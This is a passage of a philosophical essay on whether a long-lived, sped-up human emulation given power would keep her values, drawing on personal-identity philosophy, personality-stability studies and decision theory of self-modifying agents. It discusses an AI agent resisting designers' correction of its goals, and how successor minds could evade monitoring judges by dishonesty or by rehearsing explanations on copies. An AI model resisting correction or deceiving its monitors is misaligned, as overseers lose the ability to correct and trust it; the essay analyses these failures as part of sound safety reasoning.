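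An emulation could appoint a friend who lives at ordinary speed to play the wife's part, and the difference in speed would make the friend well suited to it. The Russian's wife has aged along with him, and her memory of the young idealist has faded too. The teacher's friend would have last spoken to the original teacher only seven months ago, although the woman now asking to be released from her promises is six hundred years older.

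### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's account of what links a person to her past has two parts. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering what she did, carrying out what she intended, or still having the same belief, desire or trait. By Parfit's rule of thumb, connectedness is strong if the number of these links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A teacher is strongly connected on Tuesday to herself on Monday, on Wednesday to herself on Tuesday, and so on for as long as she lives. Over a long life, she can remain continuous with her early self after she is no longer strongly connected to it.

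If each stage of a life is continuous with the next, the last stage is continuous with the first, but connectedness does not carry over in this way. A rope can be a hundred metres long although no fibre in it is longer than a metre. The teacher in year 900 could be continuous with the woman who woke up as an emulation and yet share no memory, plan or conviction with her.

In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis imagines a man called Methuselah who, like his biblical namesake, lives for 969 years. New memories crowd out his old ones. At 100 he still remembers his childhood, but at 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20. His opinions and character at 90 have vanished almost without trace by 220, and those he had at 220 have gone by 350. He learns not to set himself distant goals, because at 170 he no longer cares about what he hoped for at 40.

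Lewis agreed with Parfit that mental continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, but he also wanted to keep the ordinary belief that staying the same person matters. He therefore defined a person as a series of momentary stages that all have the right mental relation to one another, including every stage that could be added without breaking that condition. For Methuselah, he set the maximum gap between related stages at 137 years, an admittedly arbitrary number. Methuselah at 100 and Methuselah at 300 are then stages of different persons. Since a new 137-year span starts at every instant, his life contains infinitely many persons, nearly all of them overlapping with others.

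Lewis's view sounds absurd, but for most purposes he would count the persons who share Methuselah's present stage as one. His *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983) reports Parfit's objection that this reconciles the view with common sense only by misdescribing what people want when they want to survive.

How many persons Lewis would count matters little to the people outside, who want to know how long the values they trusted will last. With Lewis's cut-off of 137 years, the answer is alarming, because a mind running at 1,000 times brain speed lives through 137 subjective years in 50 calendar days.

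An emulation need not forget as Methuselah does, since a computer could store everything the teacher ever experienced. That would preserve the links of memory but might do little for the other links between the earlier and later person. Former believers usually remember what they believed, and even how it felt, without regaining their faith. Similarly, the older Russian could presumably recite his youthful speeches even though he no longer holds the ideals in them.

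Small changes can also add up to a terrible one. In a lecture that Brewminate reprints, the speaker imagines living as long as Methuselah and changing only gradually, as people do in ordinary life. By 500 he is completely self-absorbed, vicious and cruel. Because no year contains a dramatic break, neither he nor anyone near him would ever have had an obvious reason to raise the alarm.

### Boredom, or becoming someone else

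Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that a very long life must go wrong in one of two ways. The paper takes its title from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She is 342 years old but has remained at age 42 for three centuries. She is cold and bored, and singing and silence are the same to her. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

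Williams sets two conditions for wanting to live forever. The person who lives on has to be me, and my life then has to fit the aims that make me want to go on living now. He calls the most important of these aims categorical desires. They give a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see her children settled, and don't depend on the assumption that she will be alive anyway.

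If her character stays fixed, everything meaningful that could happen to someone with that character will eventually have happened. Her categorical desires will then run out, and she will be bored. If her character changes enough to prevent this boredom, her later life may not satisfy any desire she has today, so she has little reason now to hope for it.

In *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer replies to both halves of Williams's argument. He says some pleasures are used up after one experience, such as climbing a mountain to prove that you can, but others are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex or prayer. A person may tire of any of these if she has nothing else, but a sensible mixture, spread out over time, need never become dull. Fischer also argues that people's characters change a good deal between 20 and 70, and nobody thinks this makes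 a normal lifespan undesirable. Williams therefore seems to demand more constancy of an endless life than of an ordinary one.

A. G. Gorman defends a reading of Williams that avoids the charge of a double standard. But Gorman concludes that even the best version of the argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with special psychological features might enjoy living for ever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

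Fischer seems right that boredom is not inevitable, at least for someone with a taste for repeatable pleasures. But his point about change is more reassuring for the teacher than for the people she governs. She may have good reason to look forward to becoming, by steps she accepts, a person she can't now imagine. They would be ruled by that person, and her enjoyment of the change is no evidence of how she will treat them. Boredom would also be dangerous for them, because a ruler who has exhausted every harmless interest and cannot acquire new ones may start using her subjects for amusement.

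### Fifty years of questionnaires

Philosophers can stipulate how fast Methuselah changes, but psychologists try to measure change in real people. They usually assess the same people twice and correlate the results. A correlation of 1 means that people kept their relative positions, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. It doesn't capture changes that everyone shares. If the whole population became more selfish by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, so average change has to be measured separately.

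In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) followed 1,795 Americans who filled in a personality questionnaire at school in 1960 and a shorter version fifty years later. Across ten traits, the average correlation between the earlier and later scores was .23, or .31 after correcting for measurement error. With that correction, impulsiveness was the least stable trait, at .13, and getting work done responsibly was the most stable, at .43. On any given trait, about 40% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain, and 98% had done so on at least one.

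On average, people changed for the better. They became calmer, tidier and more self-confident, and scored 1.12 standard deviations higher on social sensitivity, the tendency to put oneself in another person's place. On that scale, 51% had clearly risen and about 6% had clearly declined. A sixteen-year-old told about these changes in advance would presumably approve. Much of the change in this study was therefore growing up and would not count as drift.

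*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) covered an even longer period and found almost no stability. In about 1950, Scottish teachers had rated 1,208 pupils on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Of those pupils, 174 rated themselves at age 77 and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. None of the positive correlations between the early and late ratings was statistically significant, and the highest was .12, with an interval from −.03 to .27. A more complex analysis, which adjusted for how different kinds of rater tend to rate, gave estimates of .26 for stability of moods and .22 for conscientiousness, but with very wide intervals.

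Damian and colleagues point out that Harris and colleagues used one question per characteristic and compared teachers' ratings with other people's. That could account for most of the disagreement between the studies. At 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their friends' or relatives' ratings at only .26 to .48. If a teacher's and a pupil's ratings would have correlated at about .37 on the same day, and true stability is the .31 found in the American study, the expected correlation after 63 years is about .37 × .31, or .11, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of 174.

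Age at the first measurement makes a large difference, as this table shows. The figures are correlations uncorrected for error, and those for Hawaii, Harvard and the middle-aged men come from Harris and colleagues' review of earlier work.

| People | Age at first measurement | Years between | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian schoolchildren | 6–12 | about 40 | .00 to .29 |
| Scottish pupils | 14 | 63 | −.14 to .12 |
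| American pupils | 16 | 50 | .09 to .34 |
| Harvard graduates | 22 | 45 | .19 to .38 |
| Middle-aged men | about 47 | 30 | .28 to .74 |

Larger collections of studies show the same pattern over shorter intervals. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 correlations and adjusted them to an interval of 6.7 years. Stability rose from .31 in childhood to .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. The more recent meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* finds that stability levels off earlier, in young adulthood. The teacher is past forty, so studies that start with teenagers probably exaggerate how fast she would change.

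Personality traits are not values, though, since a tidy person can be humane or cruel. Research on values covers shorter periods and gives a less consistent picture. A master's thesis that pooled the long-term studies, *Stability and change in values* (2010), found values more stable than personality traits. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found values nearly as stable as traits over three years, and also found that people became less purely self-interested and less materialistic as they aged. According to Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, an Italian study found an average correlation of .57 over two years, a New Zealand study found .58 to .60 over three, and two German panels that ran for more than 25 years showed that adults' values change over the lifespan. The correlation was no lower after three years than after two, which suggests that much of the shortfall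 from 1 is noise in the questionnaires, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

People tend to underestimate how much their values will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described this "end of history illusion" in 2013, using surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some people how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people a decade older remembered. In one survey, people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

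Most of the comparison is between different people, and memory may exaggerate past change. For personality, however, the researchers checked their results against a study that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart. Remembered change was close to the change measured in that study, while predicted change was too small. Parfit's Russian is therefore unusual, because a typical person in his position would feel sure that his ideals were final and see no need for the document.

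### Two models of decay

To extrapolate from fifty years to a thousand, we have to assume a rule for how the correlation falls. The simplest rule is that the same fraction of it survives each year. If that fraction is *s*, the correlation after *t* years is *s* to the power of *t*. With *s* at 99%, the correlation is 0.90 after ten years, 0.37 after a hundred and about 0.00004 after a thousand. The teacher's values on the first day would then be almost useless for predicting her values on the last.

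Under the other rule, part of a person's character is permanent. If that part is *c*, the correlation after *t* years is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*ᵗ, which falls towards *c* but never below it. With *c* at .3, the correlation never drops below .3, whether the teacher lives for a century or a million years.

Two measurements alone cannot show which of these rules is right. The corrected correlation of .31 after fifty years could mean that the correlation falls by about 2.3% a year and will keep falling at that rate, or that most of the fall happened by people's thirties and then stopped. Fraley and Roberts (2005) argued in *Patterns of Continuity* that the shape of the decline distinguishes the rules. They rearranged earlier data by people's ages at both measurements. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, correlations with scores in the first year of life fell quickly at first and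 then levelled off at about .2 to .3.

They then built a model in which chance events, permanent factors such as genes, and a person's dealings with her surroundings all affect a trait. When fitted to the neuroticism data from ages 1 to 30, the model had a typical error of .186, compared with .250 without the permanent factors. Some of that improvement is automatic, since adding a factor can only improve the fit, and many combinations of ages had no data. But a steady fraction lost each year does not produce the levelling-off.

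Estimates for adults put the permanent part much higher. In *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, Anusic and Schimmack (2016) attributed 83% of the differences between people's personalities to stable influences, after excluding measurement error. In Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), Schimmack described a problem with their model, which implies that people should be as similar to their earlier selves after twenty years as after ten. In an American study that measured people three times, about ten years apart, the correlations for neuroticism were .78 and .80 for the two decades but .72 over the full twenty years. Openness and agreeableness showed the same further decline, so the permanent part is probably smaller than 83%.

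The same three numbers also give an annual rate under the simple rule. If only real change lowered the correlations, the twenty-year figure would be .78 × .80, or .62. The observed figure is higher, .72, because measurement error lowers each correlation once and therefore lowers the product twice. Dividing .62 by .72 gives a reliability of .87, and dividing .72 by .87 gives a true twenty-year stability of .83, or about 99.1% a year. For conscientiousness, the same steps give about 99.6% a year, a rate that would leave less than 2% of the original stability after a thousand years.

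So the data suggest some levelling-off over the decades measured so far. They don't show that the remaining correlation is permanent, because one that fades very slowly would look the same. The table below shows three imaginary people. The first loses 2.3% of the correlation every year. The second has a permanent part of .3 and loses 10% of the rest each year. The third is like the second, except that the "permanent" part also shrinks by 0.2% a year.

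| Years | Steady loss | Permanent part | Slowly fading part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .79 | .54 | .54 |
| 20 | .63 | .39 | .37 |
| 50 | .31 | .30 | .28 |
| 100 | .10 | .30 | .25 |
| 1,000 | .00 | .30 | .04 |

Measurements at ten and twenty years are enough to identify the case of steady loss. The other two cases differ by only .02 or .03 at fifty years, which is smaller than the average margin of error in the fifty-year American study (about .04 either way, with nearly 1,800 people). They separate clearly only after centuries, and no record of one person's character can run much beyond 80 years. A larger sample would help a little, but it could not reveal a process that begins only at age 150, because nobody has yet lived that long.

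Both rules assume that the spread of human characters stays the same, which means that something must keep pulling drifting minds back towards the average. On that assumption, a correlation of zero means that the teacher has become like a stranger chosen at random. Such a person would probably not be monstrous, although random selection is a poor way to choose a ruler.

Without the pull, she would drift much further. With *s* at 99%, keeping the spread constant requires random changes of about 0.14 standard deviations a year. If changes of that size simply accumulated, after 1,000 years she would typically be about 4.5 standard deviations from where she began. Roughly one person in 100,000 is that far from the human average. Damian and colleagues found that average traits had moved further in fifty years than earlier studies had found over ten, which they take as evidence against a strong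 limit on change. But most people shared those changes, which were toward maturity, so they may be weak evidence of how one mind would drift by itself.

### Taking away other people

Some of that pull probably comes from other people, as Fraley and Roberts describe. A sociable woman chooses outgoing friends, whose company keeps her sociable. A suspicious man reads threats into harmless remarks, which makes him more suspicious. A warm person puts others at ease, and their responses keep her warm. When Fraley and Roberts removed these interactions from their simulation, the correlation between people's earlier and later selves fell much faster.

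If the teacher were the only mind running at her speed, she would lose most of this social support. A friend who wrote to her every calendar day would reach her once every 2.7 subjective years. Ordinary people also have colleagues who show mild disapproval, jobs they have to turn up to, yearly festivals, and courts that punish some ways of living. They seldom notice how much these things help them stay decent. The teacher could resolve to keep the customs by herself, but nobody would be there to see whether she did.

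Even the part of someone's character that looks permanent may depend on the people around them. Fraley and Roberts note that their model makes the same predictions if the constant factor belongs to the environment instead of the person. A woman who stays kind for fifty years might do so because of her genes or because the people around her expected kindness. Studies of people who stay in human society can't easily separate these influences. An isolated emulation of her would lose the social influence, and might lose some of the genetic influence too, because simulating a brain's activity is not the same as simulating the genes that continue to maintain it.

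Isolation could slow drift as well. Much of what changes people comes from outside, such as a bereavement, a move, a love affair or a lost job, and in the simulation nobody changed at all once the researchers removed chance. A woman alone with her books for six centuries would experience few such events. The laws and customs of the outside world would also barely change, because only seven months would pass there. If she kept consulting that world, it might keep her values more stable than any human society has kept its members' values. But the model also allows for chance inside the person, so a new idea could change her life without any outside event to prompt it. The nearest real cases are hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement, but they spend at most a few decades alone, and their brains age during that time.

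She could avoid loneliness by living among other emulations that run at the same speed. They would give her friends, gossip and customs, and would probably keep her from becoming very unlike them, but the group as a whole would still be free to change. About a tenth of the people recorded in Domesday Book, the survey of England that William the Conqueror ordered in 1085, were slaves, and few of their neighbours seem to have found this shocking. Since then, each generation has taught its values to the next through families, churches and courts, yet hardly anyone in England now shares that view of slavery.

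## Whether a person could hold their values fixed while changing their mind

People's values drift partly because people have no way to keep them fixed. The schoolteacher's mind runs on a computer, so she could save a copy of it, compare herself with the copy a century later, and try to reverse whatever had changed. But the same access to her mind would let her give herself a better memory or a quicker grasp of mathematics, and either improvement might alter what she cares about.

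### Why a rational agent protects its goals

The standard argument that her values would survive comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro was writing about the dangers of AI, not about people. An agent that can change its own goals uses its current goals to decide whether to do so. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who suggests that it should aim to burn them. The agent refuses because the change would lead to fewer books, which is bad by its current goals. It accepts a change that would make it learn faster, because that would help it look after books ever afterwards. If the teacher worked like this, she would accept every increase in capability and refuse every change of aim.

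Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its enemies see this, to deter them from attacking. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment to promote a company's products, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed and lose them all. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might change its goals to cooperate or bargain better. Someone with no rivals would have little use for such bargains. But if several people gained great capability at once, each might have good reason to become more vengeful.

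*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof that an agent of a certain kind will not choose to change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses its policy, the rule it will follow at the next step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected sum of these scores, with a score *k* steps ahead multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant scores count for less.

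Whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Goals it uses to score the future | Self it expects to act in the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The ones it will have then | Present or changed self | It adopts goals that anything would satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Present self, whatever it changes | It has no reason to avoid harmful changes |
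| Realistic | Its present ones | Changed self | It makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic program would give itself a permanent score of 1 and could then play any move, however bad. An ignorant one might damage its own circuits because it doesn't consider that the damaged program will have to play the next game. A realistic one would leave its utility function unchanged, because a program satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

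The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will do equally well by its original goals, in every situation that actually arises. To prove this, suppose that at some step the agent adopted a worse policy. Keeping the old one would have scored higher by the original goals, so switching was not the best available action. But the agent always takes the best available action, so it would never switch to a worse policy.

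### Where people fall short

People don't satisfy most of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem's agent has one utility function that ranks every possible future, whereas the teacher wants to be both honest and kind and has never decided how to trade one off against the other. This may make her values more vulnerable than the agent's. The blog essay *Value drift threat models* suggests that if somebody made its writer superintelligent without caring about the writer's values, the writer would probably lose more of them than an agent with an explicit utility function would.

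The agent also knows what each modification will do to it, but nobody knows what modifying a brain would do. It has no preferences about modification in itself, whereas a person may think it good to grow, or be revolted by the thought of editing herself. A realistic agent judges modifications by its present goals, while people often ask the hedonistic question of whether they would be happy afterwards. Because the agent chooses every change in its goals, the theorem does not cover changes that people undergo without choosing them, such as those caused by bereavement or isolation.

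It also assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, and even a small shortfall could matter a great deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. In the worst case, the value it loses from step *t* onwards, judged by its original goals, is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of ε/γ^(*t* − 1) and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is all the value there is to lose.

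The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. Suppose that each step is a year, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, so the most the agent could lose is 100. A loss of about 1.5 in 500 years counts as only 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates mistakes of 0.01 might choose a modification that leads to it. By the formula, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 years and 31 after 800, and it reaches the full 100 shortly after year 900. An agent that discounts by 5% a year instead of 1% could lose everything within about 150 years, so editing her own mind would be more dangerous for a person who discounts the future heavily.

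Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly, and they leave out any outside mechanism for correcting it. They found that an agent with slightly wrong values or beliefs doesn't get worse over time if it chooses perfectly. The teacher doesn't choose perfectly, so she can't rely on that result. Even an agent that does may do badly from the start. With the same numbers, an error of 0.01 in its beliefs could make it lose 99.5 out of 100.

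### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a simpler way to lose one's values in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered the same sum for a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by 1%. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so he takes the pill. He gets the same offer again after each pill.

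Gandhi might decide, after careful thought, that he could safely go down to 95% and no further. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95%, so he cares a little less about pacifism and 90% seems fine to him. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with a version five points below himself, twenty such decisions will remove his reluctance altogether, after a hundred pills and $100 million. He will then be what the first Gandhi refused to become, although the first Gandhi was offered less money.

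Each Gandhi judged the next few pills by his present values, as Omohundro's argument requires. But he forgot who would be deciding about the pills after that, which makes him an ignorant agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. A realistic Gandhi would foresee that each pill would lead to the next and refuse the first one. That would protect his values, but he would give up five million dollars that he could have taken safely if he had been sure of stopping.

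Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance. He could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most treasured possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an arbitrary point because it stands out. At 95%, Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%, and he may sincerely intend to stop there. The original fence holds only if, by his new standards, breaking it would be worse than giving up another million dollars.

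The teacher could copy this arrangement, but unlike Gandhi, she wouldn't know in advance how much each step would change her. An edit that doubled her reading speed might reduce her patience with slow speakers by 1% or by 30%, and she would have to live with it for some time to find out which. A fence that ruled out a type of edit would be easier to check, such as any change to the parts of her mind that produce sympathy. But sympathy presumably also depends on memory, attention and imagination, which are the things she most wants to improve.

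### Whether self-knowledge would steady her

Some people expect greater intelligence to make values more stable. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that people can guide their own minds because they can partly observe them, and that "value stability scales with introspection". Few people try this, and fewer still know much neuroscience. The post gives the example of a patient who found that an electrode in her brain gave her erotic pleasure, and who kept pressing its button and neglected everything else. Someone who understood her own brain well and could feel small changes in her reactions might notice such a habit forming and stop it.

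The argument depends on the enhanced person still being able to observe her own thinking. The post therefore proposes that a brain implant translate its working back into ordinary brain activity every few stages. It also argues that most traps of this kind are crippling, so anyone who falls into one becomes less able to affect other people. But it acknowledges that somebody who stops caring about outsiders is an important exception, because she can remain perfectly effective. It offers no defence against traps that nobody has predicted.

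One reason for doubt is that introspection is less accurate than it feels. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A cleverer person might notice more often when her own explanations are false, or she might invent more convincing ones. *HIA and X-risk part 1* accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves, but adds that this is much harder when the danger is concrete and near. Value drift over six hundred years is gradual and abstract, so people may find it easier to deceive themselves about it.

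Even perfect introspection would not have protected Gandhi's original values. At 90% he can see exactly how far he is from 100%, but he doesn't mind. Self-knowledge protects a person from changes she would reject if she noticed them, but not from a change that also alters her opinion of such changes.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem. A person who is kind in general, but has no specific commitment to the humans who already exist, might reason her way to a form of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. She might then conclude that the matter in existing people's bodies would do more good if it were turned into something else. The post's author replied that killing people isn't kind, but admitted having no principled way to select someone who would keep that commitment to existing people. The author was about 95% confident that sound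 mathematics exists for how a mind can trust a cleverer version of itself, and gave people perhaps a 10% chance of finding it before superintelligence arrives.

All this assumes that the teacher begins with her own values intact. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) rates the potential for value drift as "much higher" for emulation than for other ways of making people smarter. The structures beneath the cortex have an especially large influence on values, and they would be harder to model accurately because their physiology varies more than the cortex's does. The builders would also have to fill in, by seeing what works, many details that childhood shapes in a real person. If they mostly checked whether the emulation could reason and talk, they might accept one whose feelings were badly wrong, and the teacher would start with changed values.

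Benson-Tilsen expects genetic changes made before birth to be the most feasible method, and would stop at about seven standard deviations above average ability because going further adds unnecessary risk. But this route may change people's values too. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which lists possible harms without endorsing them all, suggests that an enhancement method might affect people's interests or values directly, or favour some mental abilities over others. People who know they are enhanced may also see themselves differently. A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected more broadly that nobody knows how to increase intelligence while maintaining preferences, in either humans or AI.

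### Safeguards and how they fail

The same comment under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes several safeguards, some of which only an emulation could use. The simplest is to change small parts one at a time, so that each new version keeps most of the old structure. This would be far less dangerous than building a new mind from scratch, and if something went wrong, the teacher would have a good idea of what caused it.

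But Gandhi lost his values through a series of small changes. Suppose the teacher's tests catch any edit that weakens her concern for others by 1% or more. Two hundred edits that each weaken it by 0.5% would all pass, leaving her with 37% of her original concern. Edits that are harmless separately can also do harm in combination. A hundred edits make 4,950 possible pairs, and she is unlikely to test them all.

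She could instead leave an earlier version of herself behind to examine the new one and reverse the change if it looks bad. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests something similar for society, which could preserve entire human minds as emulations and consult them about future choices. The earlier version would know far more about what the original teacher valued than any document could record, and this check would probably work well for the first few edits.

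After many improvements, the judge would no longer understand what she was judging. She would be like a ten-year-old who has to approve an adult's mortgage and can ask questions but must take most of the answers on trust. If the judge vetoed whatever she couldn't follow, improvement would stop at roughly her own level, but if she approved it, she would no longer be acting as a judge. According to the comment, the arrangement works much better if the new version is honest about herself, but dishonesty is one of the faults the judge is there to detect. The new version could also make copies of the judge and practise on them until she found an explanation they accepted.

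If the judge keeps running between reviews, her values will drift too. Pausing her preserves her original values, but she then wakes up in year 600 knowing nothing about the previous six centuries. She may then have to decide whether to end the existence of a woman who is 600 years older and remembers being her. Because the teacher was chosen for her decency, she would find that very hard to do.

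Using several monitors would solve part of this problem. The comment suggests that a very old version could advise a somewhat newer one, who would understand the newest version better and have the power to reverse changes. Each version would then only have to understand the next. But each might also tolerate slightly more than the one before. Gandhi at 95%, for example, would be a poor monitor of Gandhi at 90%. The chain as a whole could then let through changes that the first version would never have allowed.

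Extra monitors also help less if they all come from the same person. If ten independent monitors each missed a fifth of harmful changes, all ten would miss only about one harmful change in ten million. Ten copies of the teacher with the same blind spots could all miss the same fifth. The comment also proposes voting, but if the teacher saved a version every ten years and gave each one a vote, her original self would have about one vote in a hundred by year 1,000, and later versions could easily outvote the early ones.

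The comment puts most hope in promises. Its guess is that many of the successful cases, if there are any, would involve a mind that had promised to look after existing humans and kept its word. The person to choose would be someone who had kept promises that were difficult and required sacrifice, without expecting any reward. A promise is specific about whom it protects, so it should be harder than kindness to generalise into something that no longer protects them. It is also meant to hold when the person no longer feels like keeping it, which is the situation that drift produces.

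However, a promise binds only somebody who still cares about keeping promises, and that concern can fade like any other. The wording of the promise also needs interpretation, and over six centuries the teacher could find a reading that suited her. The comment compares her commitment to a marriage, in which two people change a great deal and still love each other, but points out that spouses grow together. The teacher would have to go on caring about people who had not grown with her and could no longer be her intellectual equals. The comment also raises the idea of making the mind believe that reward or punishment awaits it at the end, but this would require somebody of vastly superhuman intelligence to go on believing something false.

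### Fixing values also fixes their mistakes

If some combination of these safeguards worked perfectly, the Virginia planter of 1750 could have used it too, and after a thousand subjective years he would still be sure that slavery was natural. If he also held power that nobody could take from him, the result would be lock-in, a state in which particular values or rulers can no longer be changed. Forethought argues that advanced AI could make institutions serving almost any values extremely stable, so bad rulers could use the technique as well as good ones.

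Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their realistic agent. If its designers gave it the wrong goals and later tried to correct them, it would resist, because it protects its goals even when they are mistaken. If they had designed its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it would have reason to turn itself into an agent that didn't learn.

The teacher therefore risks losing what made people trust her if she lets her values change, but if she fixes them, she keeps whatever errors she already has. If long reflection tends to improve people, fixing her values on the first day would lose her most of the benefit of a long life. If it doesn't, fixing them at once might be wise.

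As a compromise, she could fix the procedure for changing her values and leave the values themselves open. For example, she might accept only changes that her earlier self would have endorsed. But the procedure may also contain mistakes, and the comment's author expects that any such structure would eventually become "a stupid broken formality" unless some version of her could edit it. The version who edits it may be one whose values have already drifted.

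Countries have the same problem with their constitutions. Germany's Basic Law lets parliament amend most of the text by a two-thirds majority but forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. Lawyers have argued about whether parliament could first repeal the article containing this ban. The arrangement is still reasonable, because it fixes only a few principles that people would be unlikely to regret fixing and leaves the rest open to correction.

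The teacher could do something similar. She might permanently forbid herself to kill people or to take away their ability to object, and leave her views on education, property and art free to change. If one of those prohibitions were mistaken, it would probably do less harm than permanent mistakes in all her other views. She would still have to work out how to apply the prohibitions. A ban on killing, for instance, leaves open whether she may delete one of two identical emulations.

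## Whether ordinary values still work in situations no human has faced

The schoolteacher may do something terrible even if she stays uncorrupted and her values never drift, because she acquired those values while making ordinary choices and now has to make very strange ones.

A thief who is also an emulation, running at 1,000 times the speed of a human brain, comes before her. She has always thought ten years in prison was fair for a crime like his. Ten years of his time would pass in less than four calendar days, but ten calendar years would be ten thousand years in a cell for him.

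Ten years used to be a clear answer because a prison sentence does several things together. It makes the offender suffer, keeps him away from his victims and gives everyone's anger time to cool. With ordinary prisoners, one number settled how much of each there would be, so she never had to ask which of them she cared about. More facts about the thief won't tell her. (Mistakes about facts and consequences are a separate danger, which comes next.)

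Ventilators did something similar to the idea of death in the mid-twentieth century. Until then, when a person's brain stopped for good, their breathing and heart soon stopped too, so hardly anyone needed to know which of these events was death. On a ventilator, the heart could keep beating for days after the brain had died. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead. Most countries eventually adopted some version of the rule, though some families and religious communities still reject it. People coped reasonably well, but this was only one new case, and they had years to argue about it. The teacher could meet dozens of such cases in a month, and nobody would be quick enough to argue back.

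### Moral theories on the same train line

*The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) describes how two qualities can go together closely in most people and still separate at the extremes. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip is probably not the one with the strongest arms. Alexander thinks happiness is similar, since the word covers being satisfied with life, feeling cheerful and finding life meaningful. Two friends could agree for years about which of their neighbours are happy, and only discover that they mean different things by the word when they try to name the happiest person alive.

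If grip and arm strength correlate at 0.8, the person with the best grip out of 10,000 will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in grip and about 3.1 in arm strength. A gap of this size is fairly harmless, because someone who chose people to help move a piano by testing their grip would still get very strong helpers.

Alexander thinks the separation is far worse for moral theories. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who believe in strict moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. They agree because people made all these theories to fit the same everyday cases. But taken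 to the limit, he suggests, utilitarianism would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have us spend all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone singing songs of praise, and strict moral rules would make us all libertarians.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) applies this to giving people more power. A utilitarian and a Christian might work together today to reduce poverty. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently but know nothing of reality, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a catastrophe, and their earlier work together would not have revealed this conflict.

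But hardly anyone who hears about the rats acts on the theory's conclusion. The result disgusts most people, so they decide that something is wrong with the theory. The teacher probably has no single theory that she would follow whatever it implied, and her disgust would stop her well before she reached a conclusion like this one. Her disgust, sympathy and sense of fairness protect her only as long as they still respond sensibly to cases this strange.

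### A small region where values make sense

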